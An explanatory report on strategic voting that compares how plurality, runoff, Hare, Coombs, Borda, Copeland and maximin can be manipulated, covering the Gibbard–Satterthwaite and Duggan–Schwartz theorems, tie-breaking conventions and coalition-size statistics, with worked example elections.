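# How Coombs, Copeland, Hare and other standard voting methods can be manipulated

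## The voting rules and what it means to manipulate one

Strategic voting means submitting a ballot that misstates one's preferences to get a better result. Nobody has a reason to do this when a majority vote decides between two candidates. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates, strategic voting works at least sometimes under every voting rule an electorate would be likely to accept. But the rules differ a good deal in how often it works and in which false ballots succeed. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, have been measuring those differences since the 1980s.

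Hare, Coombs and Copeland are classic rules for electing a single winner from ranked ballots. Hare, which Americans know as ranked-choice or instant-runoff voting, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes. Coombs instead removes the candidate ranked last by the most voters. Copeland compares every pair of candidates in a two-way contest.

### Ballots, majorities and cycles

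A ranked ballot lists the candidates from best to worst. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), or six for three candidates and 24 for four. A profile is the list of all n voters' rankings in one election, so there are (m!)ⁿ possible profiles, or 216 for three voters and three candidates. A ballot is sincere if it states the voter's true order of preference.

Any profile determines the result of a two-way contest between each pair of candidates. X beats Y if more ballots rank X above Y than Y above X, regardless of where the other candidates appear. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in this way, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French theorist of voting.

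Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Condorcet discussed such majority cycles in 1785.

We will compare the rules using one election with 100 voters, based on an example that Green-Armytage (2013) gives in percentages in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*. He suggests picturing candidate A as right of centre, B as left of centre and C as further left.

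| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | A > B > C |
| 24 | B > A > C |
| 24 | B > C > A |
| 3 | C > B > A |

B beats A by 51 to 49 and C by 97 to 3, so B is the Condorcet winner. A beats C by 73 to 27.

### How each rule counts

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first-place votes and ignores the rest of the ballot. Runoff, which is used in French presidential elections, sends the two candidates with the most first-place votes to a second round unless someone already has a majority.

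Hare eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice still in the race, and repeats until one candidate remains. Officials usually stop once a candidate has a majority, which saves work and cannot change the winner. With three candidates, Hare and runoff pick the same winner from the same rankings, because eliminating the last-place candidate leaves the top two.

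Coombs also eliminates candidates in rounds, but each round removes the candidate with the most last places. Some versions stop as soon as a candidate has a majority of first places, and others continue until one candidate remains. Under Coombs, this choice can change the winner.

Borda gives a candidate m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero for a last place. Taylor explains in *Social Choice and the Mathematics of Manipulation* that a candidate's Borda score also equals the total number of votes the candidate gets across all their two-way contests. In the running election, B gets 51 votes against A and 97 against C, for a score of 148. Two elimination rules use this score. Baldwin repeatedly drops the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson repeatedly drops every candidate whose score is below the average.

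Copeland scores each candidate by wins minus losses in the two-way contests and elects the candidate with the highest score. The margin of a win doesn't matter. Maximin finds the largest number of voters who oppose each candidate in any one contest, and elects the candidate for whom this number is smallest.

Copeland and maximin always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Under Copeland, only a Condorcet winner can get the maximum score. Under maximin, fewer than half the voters oppose a Condorcet winner in each pairwise contest, while every other candidate has at least one contest in which at least half the voters oppose them.

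The table gives the sincere count under each rule. Where a rule takes two rounds, a semicolon separates them.

| Rule and score | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: first places | 49 | 48 | 3 | A |
| Runoff: votes | 49; 49 | 48; 51 | 3; out | B |
| Hare: first places | 49; 49 | 48; 51 | 3; out | B |
| Coombs: last places | 27; 51 | 0; 49 | 73; out | B |
| Borda: points | 122 | 148 | 30 | B |
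| Baldwin and Nanson: points | 122; 49 | 148; 51 | 30; out | B |
| Copeland: wins minus losses | 0 | +2 | −2 | B |
| Maximin: most voters against | 51 | 49 | 97 | B |

Only plurality elects A, because it doesn't count the fact that the three voters who put C first prefer B to A. Both versions of Coombs elect B, because once C is out, B has 51 first places and A has 51 last places.

This agreement is specific to this profile and easily disappears with a fourth candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 19 voters: seven rank A>B>C>D, five B>C>D>A, four D>B>C>A and three C>D>A>B.

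- Under runoff A and B go through with seven and five first places, and A wins by 10 to 9.
- Under Hare C goes out first and C's three ballots lift D to seven. B, with five, goes out next, and all five ballots pass to D, who beats A by 12 to 7.
- Under Coombs A goes out at once, with nine last places, which leaves B with a majority of first places.

This profile also has a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so no Condorcet winner exists. B and C tie under Copeland with a score of +1 each, while Borda and maximin both choose B. Without a tie-breaking rule for ties like Copeland's, it is unclear what a voter gains or loses from the tie.

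### Where the rules come from, and where Hare is in use

Thomas Hare introduced the idea of successively eliminating the candidate with the fewest first choices in a scheme of proportional representation published in 1859. Green-Armytage traces the Coombs rule to a 1964 publication by Clyde Coombs. The Copeland rule takes its name from an unpublished 1951 note by A. H. Copeland, though Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, also credits it to Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Catalan philosopher.

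Of these three rules, only Hare is widely used in public elections. Australia uses it to elect its House of Representatives. In *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting* (2026), Skinner reported that Alaska is one of three US states that use ranked-choice voting and that some other states have banned it. In *A big night for ranked choice voting* (2026), Meredith Sumpter of FairVote, which campaigns for the method, counted Alaska, Maine and 14 cities and counties that used it in the November 2026 elections. Her count may include some races with several winners.

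In the same election, Alaskans voted against repealing the system by 53.52 to 46.48 percent, according to unofficial results that Percival reported in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (2026). The race for governor needed no eliminations because Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins had a majority of first choices.

### What counts as manipulation

A voter manipulates an election by submitting an insincere ranking that, with all other ballots unchanged, produces a winner she prefers to the one who would have won if she had voted sincerely. A rule is manipulable if this is possible in at least one profile.

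*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives a small example. Three voters use plurality, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. One voter puts A first and another puts B first. The third truly ranks C>B>A. If she votes sincerely, the three candidates tie and A, her least favorite, wins. If she puts B first instead, B wins by two votes to one.

She has to know, or guess well, how the other two will vote. The formal definition assumes that she knows. Grossi finds this reasonable for a small committee or where good polls exist, and otherwise treats it as a worst-case assumption, because nobody can tell in advance how much a manipulator will know and it is safer to assume she knows everything.

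One ballot rarely changes the winner in a large electorate, so much of the literature studies coalitions. A coalition manipulates when its members change their ballots together and all of them prefer the new winner to the candidate who would have won under sincere voting.

Grossi illustrates manipulation with a debate in the Roman Senate over the freedmen of a dead consul, whom some suspected of killing him. In his version, 102 senators rank acquittal above banishment above death, 101 rank banishment above acquittal above death, and 100 rank death above banishment above acquittal. Pliny, who was presiding and wanted an acquittal, called for a plurality vote, which acquittal would win with 102 votes if everyone voted sincerely. According to Grossi, the 100 senators who wanted death voted for banishment instead, so it won with 201 votes, although with his numbers two of them switching would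 have been enough.

Those senators were compromising, which means ranking a candidate higher to keep someone worse from winning. Burying means ranking a strong rival lower to help a preferred candidate win. The push-over strategy means supporting a weak candidate in early rounds so that a favourite faces an easier opponent in the last round.

"Manipulation" is a technical term here and need not imply anything underhand. Conitzer and Walsh acknowledge that some theorists don't consider it a threat to democracy, but list several drawbacks. A candidate most people like may lose because everybody expects it, and the insincere ballots then hide how popular the candidate was. Well-informed voters use their votes more effectively than others do. And the effort voters put into outguessing each other is mostly wasted, even if they are all equally good at it.

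Concern about manipulation dates back at least to Borda. When members of the French Academy of Sciences objected that voters could manipulate his method, he replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that better design cannot remove the problem altogether. It covers rules that accept any ranking from any voter and always name exactly one winner, without using chance. If there are at least three candidates and each of them wins in at least one profile, such a rule is either manipulable or a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

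Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived his version from the broader result that only trivial games guarantee every player a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Satterthwaite's paper followed in 1975.

A more direct proof, close to the one in Grossi's notes, starts from a rule that nobody can ever manipulate. Suppose X wins, and one voter then changes her ballot in a way that keeps everyone who was below X still below X. Then X must still win. For suppose that Z won instead:

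- If her old ballot had Z above X, a voter with that true ranking would gain by switching to the new ballot.
- If it had X above Z, the new ballot does too, and a voter whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old.

Either way somebody could manipulate, which contradicts the starting point.

A group of voters is "blocking" if, for any two candidates X and Y, Y cannot win when every member of the group ranks X above Y. The whole electorate is blocking, and if it is split into two groups, exactly one of them is blocking.

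The key step is to show that when groups G and H are both blocking, the voters who belong to both are also blocking. Suppose these shared voters rank X>Y>Z, the rest of H rank Y>Z>X, the rest of G rank Z>X>Y, and everybody else ranks Z>Y>X, with any other candidates below these three. Y cannot win because all of G rank X above Y, and Z cannot win because all of H rank Y above Z. If the shared voters were not blocking, the remaining voters would be, and since they all rank Z above X, X could not win either. No candidate could then win, which is impossible.

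The overlap of blocking groups is therefore also blocking. Suppose no single voter were blocking. Then for each voter, the group of all the others would be blocking, and so would the overlap of all those groups. But that overlap is empty, and an empty group cannot be blocking because the whole electorate is. So some single voter is blocking, and that voter is a dictator.

The proof depends on a cycle among three candidates, so it does not apply to elections with two. Under majority rule with two candidates, a false ballot only takes a vote from the candidate the voter prefers.

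Dropping one of the other conditions is only a limited help. A rule can use chance, for example, but Conitzer and Walsh report a later theorem of Gibbard's that such a rule is immune to manipulation only if it amounts to a lottery over rules in which either at most one voter's ballot matters or at most two candidates can ever win.

Limiting which preferences voters may have can also prevent manipulation. In the running election, all four rankings fit a line from A through B to C, so nobody puts B last. If every voter's preferences were certain to fit such a line, one could order the voters by their favourites and elect the middle voter's favourite, here B. A voter to one side of the middle could then only push the result further from her own position by misreporting. But a real voter can submit A>C>B, which does not fit the line. Conitzer and Walsh point out that declaring such ballots invalid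 would only force people who sincerely hold that ranking to submit a false one.

The theorem guarantees at least one profile in which one voter can gain by casting a false ballot. It does not establish how many such profiles a rule has or which kind of false ballot works in them, and Hare, Coombs and Copeland differ greatly in both respects. Green-Armytage notes that there is no universally accepted measure of vulnerability. Most commonly, researchers estimate the fraction of elections in which manipulation is logically possible, which requires an assumption about how preferences vary across the electorate. They must also decide whether to count the elections that one voter can turn or those that a coalition can, since a rule that a single voter can rarely manipulate may still be highly vulnerable to coalitions.

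## When the outcome is a tie: what counts as a gain

Under plurality, A wins the 100-voter election with 49 first places to B's 48. If one of the three voters who rank C>B>A puts B first instead, A and B tie with 49 each. She prefers B to A, so the tie looks better to her than an outright win for A. But manipulation is defined by comparing one winner with another, and her changed vote produces two winners.

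The classic rules often produce ties in small elections. When three voters choose among three candidates by plurality, all three candidates tie in 48 of the 216 profiles. Copeland can produce ties in large electorates too, because any majority cycle among three candidates gives each of them one win and one loss.

No rule can avoid ties without favouring some voter or candidate. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, give the case where half the voters favour A and half favour B. A rule that treats all voters alike and both candidates alike cannot pick one, so something outside the count has to decide. US states sometimes draw lots, and the Vice President breaks ties in the Senate. In one of Taylor's examples, a university department votes on whom to hire, and the chair or the dean may choose among the tied candidates.

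When an election can end in a tie, a voter deciding whether to lie must compare sets of winners, and her ranking of the candidates doesn't settle every comparison. Someone who ranks A>B>C>D might prefer a tie between A and D to a tie between B and C, or the reverse.

### Four tests for a gain

Call the candidates who win under sincere voting the old winners, and those who win after the false ballot the new winners. The literature uses four main tests of whether the voter has gained:

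- Single-winner test: there is one old winner and one new winner, and she prefers the new one.
- Weak dominance: every new winner is at least as good as every old winner, and at least one new winner is strictly better than at least one old winner.
- Optimist's test: the best new winner is better than the best old winner.
- Pessimist's test: the worst new winner is better than the worst old winner.

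The single-winner test is common in teaching. Macmillan's textbook section *An Introduction to Manipulability* uses it because a ranking alone doesn't show which of two ties a voter prefers. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) defines the other three tests. An optimist in effect assumes the tie-break will go her way, and a pessimist assumes it will go against her.

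A gain on the single-winner test is also a gain on the other three. A gain by weak dominance is always a gain for an optimist or a pessimist, and sometimes for both, because the worst new winner is at least as good as the best old one. But a gain for an optimist or a pessimist isn't always a gain by weak dominance. If a voter ranks A>B>C and her false ballot replaces B with a tie between A and C, an optimist gains and a pessimist loses. This isn't a gain by weak dominance, because C is worse than B.

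The voter who turned A's plurality win into a tie between A and B has gained under the weak dominance criterion, and also if she is an optimist. If she is a pessimist, she is no better off, since A may still win.

### A five-voter election

Holliday and Pacuit give an election in which the choice of test decides everything.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C |
| 2 | A > B > C |
| 3 | B > A > C |
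| 4 | C > B > A |
| 5 | C > B > A |

B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so Copeland elects B. Borda also elects B, with six points for B, five for A and four for C.

Suppose voter 1 submits A>C>B. Under Borda, B loses a point and C gains one, which leaves all three candidates with five points. Under Copeland, C now beats B three to two, while B still beats A and A still beats C. These results form a cycle, so all three tie again.

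Voter 1 has replaced B, her second choice, with a tie among all the candidates. An optimist would count this as a gain because A may now win, but a pessimist would not because C may win. It isn't a gain under weak dominance, and the single-winner test doesn't apply. If a fair draw settles the tie, lying improves her expected outcome only if she values B below the midpoint between C and A.

When everyone votes sincerely, Hare elects A. B has the fewest first places and drops out, and voter 3's ballot passes to A, who beats C by three to two. Voter 1 has no reason to lie because her favourite already wins. Voter 4, however, can gain by submitting B>C>A. C then drops out instead of B, and B beats A by three to two. She prefers B to A, and each is a sole winner, so the change counts as a gain on every test.

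A different five-voter election, from Brandt and Lederer, produces smaller changes. Two voters rank A>B>C and two rank C>A>B. The fifth truly ranks B>C>A but submits C>B>A. Brandt and Lederer use this election to show that plurality, Borda, maximin and other rules can be manipulated. The table adds Copeland and Hare.

| Rule | Old winners | New winners | Tests that count a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
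| Plurality | A, C | C | Weak dominance, pessimist |
| Maximin | A, C | C | Weak dominance, pessimist |
| Borda | A | A, C | Weak dominance, optimist |
| Copeland | A, B, C | C | Pessimist |
| Hare | C | C | None |

Under plurality and maximin, the voter's false ballot removes her last choice from a tie. Under Borda, it lifts C into a tie with A. Under Copeland, it gets rid of A, but she also loses B, her favourite, so the change isn't a gain under weak dominance. Under Hare, the false ballot gains her nothing, because B drops out first and her sincere ballot passes to C anyway.

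### Borda with three candidates

With three candidates and any number of voters, no single voter can replace one sole Borda winner with another she prefers, even though Borda has a reputation for being easy to manipulate.

Suppose B is the sole Borda winner and A is any candidate the voter prefers to B. Borda scores are whole numbers, so B leads A by at least one point. Her sincere ballot gives A one point more than B if they are adjacent and two more if C is ranked between them. No ballot can give A more than a two-point advantage over B, so by lying she can reduce B's lead by at most one point. This can create a tie but cannot make A the sole winner.

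With four candidates, one candidate can lead another by up to three points on a ballot, so a voter can close a gap of two, and the argument fails. Macmillan's example needs only two voters. One ranks A>B>C>D and the other B>C>A>D, so B wins with five points to A's four. If the first voter only moves B to the bottom, submitting A>C>D>B, C ties with A. To make A the sole winner, she has to submit A>D>C>B, which gives A four points, B and C three each, and D two.

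The three-candidate result is therefore narrow. It also depends on ignoring ties, since the fifth voter in the second election above gained by weak dominance under Borda with three candidates.

### How the standard rules come out

Taylor's book classifies the standard rules by tests of this kind. Holliday and Pacuit cite it for the three-candidate Borda result. A University of Wisconsin course page, *The Manipulability of Voting Systems*, gives single-winner results for the other rules in the table below. The results are for one voter acting alone.

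| Rule | Can she gain on the single-winner test? | Can she gain by weak dominance? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes |
| Borda, three candidates | No | Yes |
| Borda, four or more candidates | Yes | Yes |
| Runoff | Yes | Yes |
| Hare | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet's method | No | No |

Plurality passes the single-winner test for much the same reason as three-candidate Borda. The winner leads by at least one vote, and a voter can add only one vote to the candidate she wants to help. She can't take a vote away from the winner unless the winner is her own favourite. But two voters acting together can change the winner in the 100-voter election, where two of those who rank C>B>A can give B 50 first places to A's 49.

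Condorcet's method here means electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and declaring everybody tied if there isn't. Macmillan's textbook *Majority Rule and Condorcet's Method* proves that it passes the single-winner test. Suppose B is the Condorcet winner and a voter prefers A. B beats A even with her ballot counted for A, so B will beat A whatever she submits, and A can't become the Condorcet winner. But she may be able to stop B from winning by creating a cycle, as voter 1 did in the first five-voter election. The textbook doesn't count this as manipulation but acknowledges that a voter might well prefer no winner to one who isn't her favourite.

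Far more rules count as manipulable under weak dominance. Holliday and Pacuit found a single election in which all the other rules in this report can be manipulated. Its four voters rank A>B>C>D, B>D>C>A, C>A>B>D and C>A>B>D. Plurality, runoff, Hare, Coombs, Borda, Baldwin, Nanson, Copeland and maximin all elect C. If the first voter copies the second and submits B>D>C>A, all of these rules return a tie between B and C, which is a gain for her because she prefers B to C.

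The result depends on a convention for ties during the count, and other conventions can give different winners. Holliday and Pacuit's versions of Hare and Coombs eliminate all the candidates who tie for elimination in a round, unless that would leave nobody, in which case all the remaining candidates win.

Brandt and Lederer use a slightly more generous test, which they trace to the theorist Peter Fishburn. A voter gains if she prefers every candidate she adds to all the old winners, and prefers all the new winners to every candidate she removes. For someone who ranks A>B>C, cutting a tie among A, B and C down to A and B is a gain under this test but not under weak dominance. They cite Taylor for the finding that voters can manipulate scoring rules, such as plurality and Borda, and runoff rules under this test.

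The rules that pass are not very decisive. One elects every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first. Another elects every candidate except those whom all voters rank below the same rival. Condorcet's method and the top cycle also pass. The top cycle elects the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. With three candidates and an odd number of voters, it gives the same outcome as Copeland, and neither rule then allows a gain by weak dominance.

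### The Duggan–Schwartz theorem

If a gain for either an optimist or a pessimist counts as manipulation, almost every voting rule can be manipulated. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved this in a 1992 working paper. Their theorem covers rules that may return ties, with at least three candidates, each of whom is the sole winner in some profile. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying under such a rule, there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

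Ianovski (2016), in *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem*, calls such a voter a weak dictator, while Holliday and Pacuit call her a "nominator". "Nominator" is more accurate because she can always put her favourite into the final tie but can't control who else is in it or who wins the tie-break.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows as a special case. If a rule never returns a tie, the best winner and the worst winner are the same candidate, so optimists, pessimists and everyone else agree on what counts as a gain. A voter whose favourite is always among the winners is then a dictator, because there is only ever one winner.

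A rule with a nominator can still be fair. If a rule elects every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first, then every voter is a nominator. An optimist can't gain by lying, because her honest vote already puts her favourite among the winners. A pessimist can't remove any candidate whom another voter ranked first, and adding a candidate never improves the worst outcome.

If a rule treats voters alike and one voter is a nominator, all of them are, so every candidate with even one first place must be among the winners. In the 100-voter election, such a rule would have to return a tie among A, B and C, although only three people put C first. Plurality, runoff, Hare, Coombs, Borda, Copeland and maximin all return a single winner there, so the theorem implies that, under each of them, an optimist or a pessimist can gain in some profile.

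The formulation in terms of optimists and pessimists comes from Taylor. Duggan and Schwartz instead considered voters who assign probabilities to the ways a tie might be broken and lie if this raises their expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the value they place on each outcome. These voters must give both the best and the worst candidate in any tie some chance of winning. Ianovski shows that the two formulations are equivalent.

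An optimist gains by lying if the new winners include a candidate, X, who is better than all the old winners. A voter who values X highly enough will then want to lie, however small a chance she gives X of winning. Similarly, a pessimist gains if the worst old winner is worse than all the new ones, and a voter who dislikes that candidate strongly enough will want to lie. Conversely, if a voter expects the best and the worst of the tied candidates to win with probability one half each, lying can raise her expected utility only if the new best winner is better than the old best or the new worst is better than the old worst.

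The theorem is open to criticism because it counts a rule as manipulable if some conceivable voter with the right ranking would gain by lying, however extreme her preferences have to be. Brandt and Lederer object that results of this type assume that a voter who ranks A>B>C would lie to replace a tie between A and C with a win for B. There may be no such voter. Someone with this ranking who expects a coin toss to settle the tie, and who values B at less than halfway between C and A, would rather keep the tie.

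### Fixing the tie-break in advance

Many studies avoid comparing sets by fixing an order of the candidates in advance and breaking ties in favor of the tied candidate who comes first in that order. Every profile then has exactly one winner, so the single-winner test is enough.

Whether a false ballot counts as a gain can depend on the tie-breaking order. In the first five-voter election, B wins if voter 1 votes honestly, but her false ballot produces a three-way tie under both Borda and Copeland. If the order puts A first, her favourite wins and she gains. If it puts B first, the winner doesn't change. If it puts C first, her last choice wins and she is worse off.

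In the three-voter plurality election that Conitzer and Walsh use, everyone voting sincerely produces a three-way tie. The voter who ranks C>B>A gains by voting for B instead, but only because the tie-breaking order favours A. If the order put C first, she would get her favourite by voting sincerely.

A fixed tie-breaking order also removes the protection that plurality and three-candidate Borda have under the single-winner test. Under either rule, one voter can at most force a tie, but a suitable order turns that tie into a win. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees some manipulation of this kind, because a rule with a fixed tie-break always produces exactly one winner. In the 100-voter election under plurality, a single voter who moves from C to B elects B if B comes before A in the order, and achieves nothing if A comes first.

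A voter needs to know the tie-breaking order to take advantage of it. Holliday and Pacuit consider three-candidate Borda with at least four voters and a voter who has no idea which order will apply. They prove that no false ballot is certain to help her. To be certain, she would have to prefer every winner under the false ballot to every winner under her honest one, since the order might put any of them first. The new winners would then all be candidates who had been at least one point behind the old winners. Her honest ballot already ranks the new winners higher, so a false ballot can close the gap by only one point. The old winners therefore still have at least as many points as the new ones and remain among the winners, so she can't be sure of a gain.

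## Plurality, runoff and Borda: compromising and burying in their simplest form

### Plurality

Plurality counts only the first place on each ballot, so the only lie that can help a voter is to put someone other than their favourite first. This is compromising, and it is how two C>B>A voters can elect B in the 100-voter election. Burying can't work, because a voter who wants to replace the winner already ranks the winner below first place, and moving the winner lower doesn't change any totals.

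Green-Armytage gives a simple test for whether a coalition can elect some candidate Q. Everyone who prefers Q to the sincere winner puts Q first, and the coalition succeeds if Q then wins. If Q loses, nothing else these voters do will help, since they can't give Q more votes or the other candidates fewer. In the running example, the 51 voters who prefer B to A can elect B, but the 27 who prefer C to A can't elect C.

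Q need not be the runner-up. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules*, give an election in which four voters rank A>B>C, three rank B>C>A and two rank C>A>B. A wins with four votes. The only voters who prefer B to A already vote for B, so they cannot make B win. The best they can do is switch to C, who was in third place and now wins by five votes to four.

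If a majority prefers another candidate to the plurality winner, that majority can elect the other candidate by compromising. Therefore, if there are no pairwise ties, plurality is open to compromising whenever its winner is not a Condorcet winner.

Plurality is hard on small parties. C's supporters have a reason to vote for B, and C has a reason not to stand, because B would beat A by 51 to 49 in a two-way race. Green-Armytage calls C's decision not to stand strategic exit. In his simulations, plurality creates incentives for compromising and for strategic exit more often than the other rules he examines. He suggests that these incentives may explain much of Duverger's law, the tendency of countries that use plurality to have two dominant parties. Party primaries fit this explanation because they settle in advance which of several similar candidates will stand.

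### Runoff

Under runoff the three C>B>A voters can safely vote for C, since B wins anyway. Compromising becomes useful when the acceptable candidate would otherwise miss the final. Suppose C were more popular:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 42 | A > B > C |
| 14 | B > A > C |
| 12 | B > C > A |
| 32 | C > B > A |

A and C reach the final with 42 and 32 first places, and A wins it by 56 to 44. If four of the C>B>A voters put B first, B gets 30 first places to C's 28, so B reaches the final instead of C and beats A by 58 to 42.

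Under Green-Armytage's general condition, to elect Q in place of the sincere winner W, the coalition must be able to put both Q and some opponent X in the final, and Q must be able to beat X there. Q gets the votes of everyone who prefers Q to X, and of coalition members who prefer X but have agreed to support Q because they prefer Q to W. In a separate second round, those members would have a good reason to break the agreement. X may be W, as in the example, or a weak candidate whom the coalition has helped into the final (the push-over strategy).

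Burying fails under runoff too. The first round counts only first places, and if Q meets W in the final, a voter who prefers Q to W already votes for Q.

No coalition can change the runoff result in the running election. Green-Armytage proves that this is true whenever the Condorcet winner has more than a third of the first places, and B has 48 of 100. B's supporters have no reason to defect, and two other candidates can't both overtake B, because all three would then have more than a third of the vote. So B reaches the final, where a majority prefers B to any opponent. Green-Armytage also states, without giving the proof, that compromising can't succeed under runoff in any election where it can't succeed under plurality.

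### Borda

Borda proposed his method as a remedy for plurality. In *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin*, he attacked the "generally received opinion" that the candidate with the most votes is always the one the electors want. But his method gives points for every position, so a voter can gain by ranking a rival lower as well as by ranking an ally higher.

In the running example, B wins with 148 points to A's 122. The 49 voters who rank A>B>C already give A the full two points, so they can't raise A's score. They can lower B's score by submitting A>C>B, which moves one point from B to C on each ballot.

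| A>B>C voters who bury B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 148 | 30 |
| 26 | 122 | 122 | 56 |
| 27 | 122 | 121 | 57 |
| 49 | 122 | 99 | 79 |

So 26 voters can force a tie and 27 can elect A outright.

Compromising can also work. If exactly 27 voters bury B, two of the C>B>A voters can put B first and raise B to 123 points, one more than A. If all 49 bury B, the three C>B>A voters can raise B only to 102, still below A's 122.

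Burying can elect a third candidate by giving them the points taken from the rival, a danger that compromising under plurality lacks. If the 24 B>A>C voters bury A by moving A to last place, and all 49 A>B>C voters do the same to B, C wins with 103 points to B's 99 and A's 98.

In *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, Lehtinen (2007) describes when a voter who is unsure how others will vote is tempted to bury or compromise. Burying suits someone who cares little for her second choice, expects a close race between that candidate and her favourite, and thinks her last choice has no real chance. If she is wrong about her last choice's chances, she may help elect that candidate. Compromising suits someone who has given up on her favourite winning and likes her second choice much better than her third. She risks abandoning a favourite who could have won.

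### Is Borda unusually easy to manipulate?

According to Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, the critics Borda answered with his remark about honest men had burying in mind. The Academy of Sciences adopted the Borda count anyway, around year VI of the revolutionary calendar (1797–98), and apparently dropped it by year VIII under Bonaparte's influence, according to the biographical page *Jean-Charles de Borda*.

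Many later writers have treated Borda as especially vulnerable, and there is some support for this. Smith (1999), in *Manipulability measures of common social choice functions*, compared it with plurality and two rules based on pairwise contests, and found Borda especially manipulable by a single voter who knows all the other ballots. Nitzan (1985), in *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation*, had already found that Borda is consistently more vulnerable than plurality to individual manipulation only when there are few voters.

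Kelly doubted that Borda deserved its reputation for being easy to manipulate. With two voters, three candidates and alphabetical tie-breaking, at least one voter can manipulate Borda in 14 of the 36 profiles. Kelly generated 50,000 rules by choosing a winner at random for each profile, and on average they were manipulable in about 31 profiles. Only one did as well as Borda. Kelly acknowledged that this is weak evidence in Borda's favor, since nearly all such rules are terrible in other ways. His comparison with rules that treat all candidates alike is a little more informative. Of the 727 such rules without a dictator, only four are less manipulable than a version of Borda that breaks ties by the first voter's ranking.

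Saari gave a stronger defence of Borda in *Susceptibility to manipulation*. He compared all positional rules, which award a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot, by how often a small group could reverse the order of two candidates. With three candidates, Borda was the least vulnerable and plurality was among the most vulnerable. Borda gives each strategic voter more influence over the gap between two candidates, but fewer profiles are close enough to a tie for a small group to change the order. Saari conceded that the extra influence matters more when the group is large and well coordinated, and that Borda should then do badly.

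A weakness of Saari's measure is that it counts a success whenever the group moves Q above W, even if a third candidate then overtakes both. Pritchard and Wilson don't generally accept this as manipulation. Saari warned against reading too much into any one ranking of voting rules, because he had proved that any positional rule can come out best under suitable assumptions about the electorate.

Extra candidates can make Borda easier to manipulate. Quiggin (2004), in *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, argues that strategic voting would make Borda completely unworkable if anyone were free to stand. If eight candidates whom every voter ranks below A, B and C join the running election, B still leads A by 26 points. But an A>B>C voter can now move B from second place to eleventh, which lowers B's score by nine points instead of one. Three such voters can therefore put A ahead of B,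 which previously took 27.

Lehtinen accepts that people will vote strategically under Borda but disputes that this is bad. He simulated elections with three candidates and 201 voters who had imperfect information about each other's preferences. The candidate with the highest total utility won more often when voters were strategic than when they were sincere. A sincere Borda ballot can't show whether a voter likes her second choice almost as much as her first or can barely tolerate him, but this difference affects whether she votes strategically. Candidates with strong support therefore tend to gain more from strategic votes than they lose. Lehtinen found similar benefits under most common rules, so he doesn't treat this as a clear reason to prefer Borda.

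### How many voters it takes

Accounting for the size of the coalition resolves much of the disagreement. Pritchard and Wilson worked out exactly which coalitions succeed under positional rules with three candidates. Suppose W wins when everyone votes sincerely, the coalition wants Q, and Z is the third candidate.

- Voters who rank Q>Z>W can do nothing more, because they already give Q the most points and W the fewest.
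- Voters who rank Q>W>Z can bury W. Each takes one point from W under Borda and none under plurality.
- Voters who rank Z>Q>W can compromise. Each adds one point to Q under either rule.

Under both rules, the coalition needs enough of these points to close the gap between W and Q. It must also lift Q above the average of the three scores, since otherwise W or Z would still be ahead. In the running election, the Borda gap is 26, which gives the 26 and 27 found above.

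They then counted every possible election with 150 voters and three candidates. The table shows the percentage of elections that a coalition of a given size or smaller can manipulate, under two assumptions about preferences. In the first, every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. The second is impartial culture, in which each voter's ranking is drawn independently and all six are equally likely.

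| Coalition size, at most | Plurality, equal divisions | Borda, equal divisions | Plurality, impartial culture | Borda, impartial culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 13.7 | 81.9 | 59.1 |
| 20 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 97.5 | 87.4 |
| 50 | 28.9 | 47.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
| Any size | 29.2 | 49.7 | 98.2 | 99.6 |

These figures include coalitions that only force a tie, which a random draw settles. Borda does better than plurality against coalitions of up to ten voters but worse against coalitions of up to 50, so Saari and the critics can both be right.

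Plurality's advantage against large coalitions comes mostly from one-sided elections. If more than half the voters put the same candidate first, no coalition can change a plurality result. Such a majority occurs in about 56 percent of large elections under the first assumption, but rarely under impartial culture, which makes nearly all elections close. Plurality's advantage therefore almost vanishes under impartial culture.

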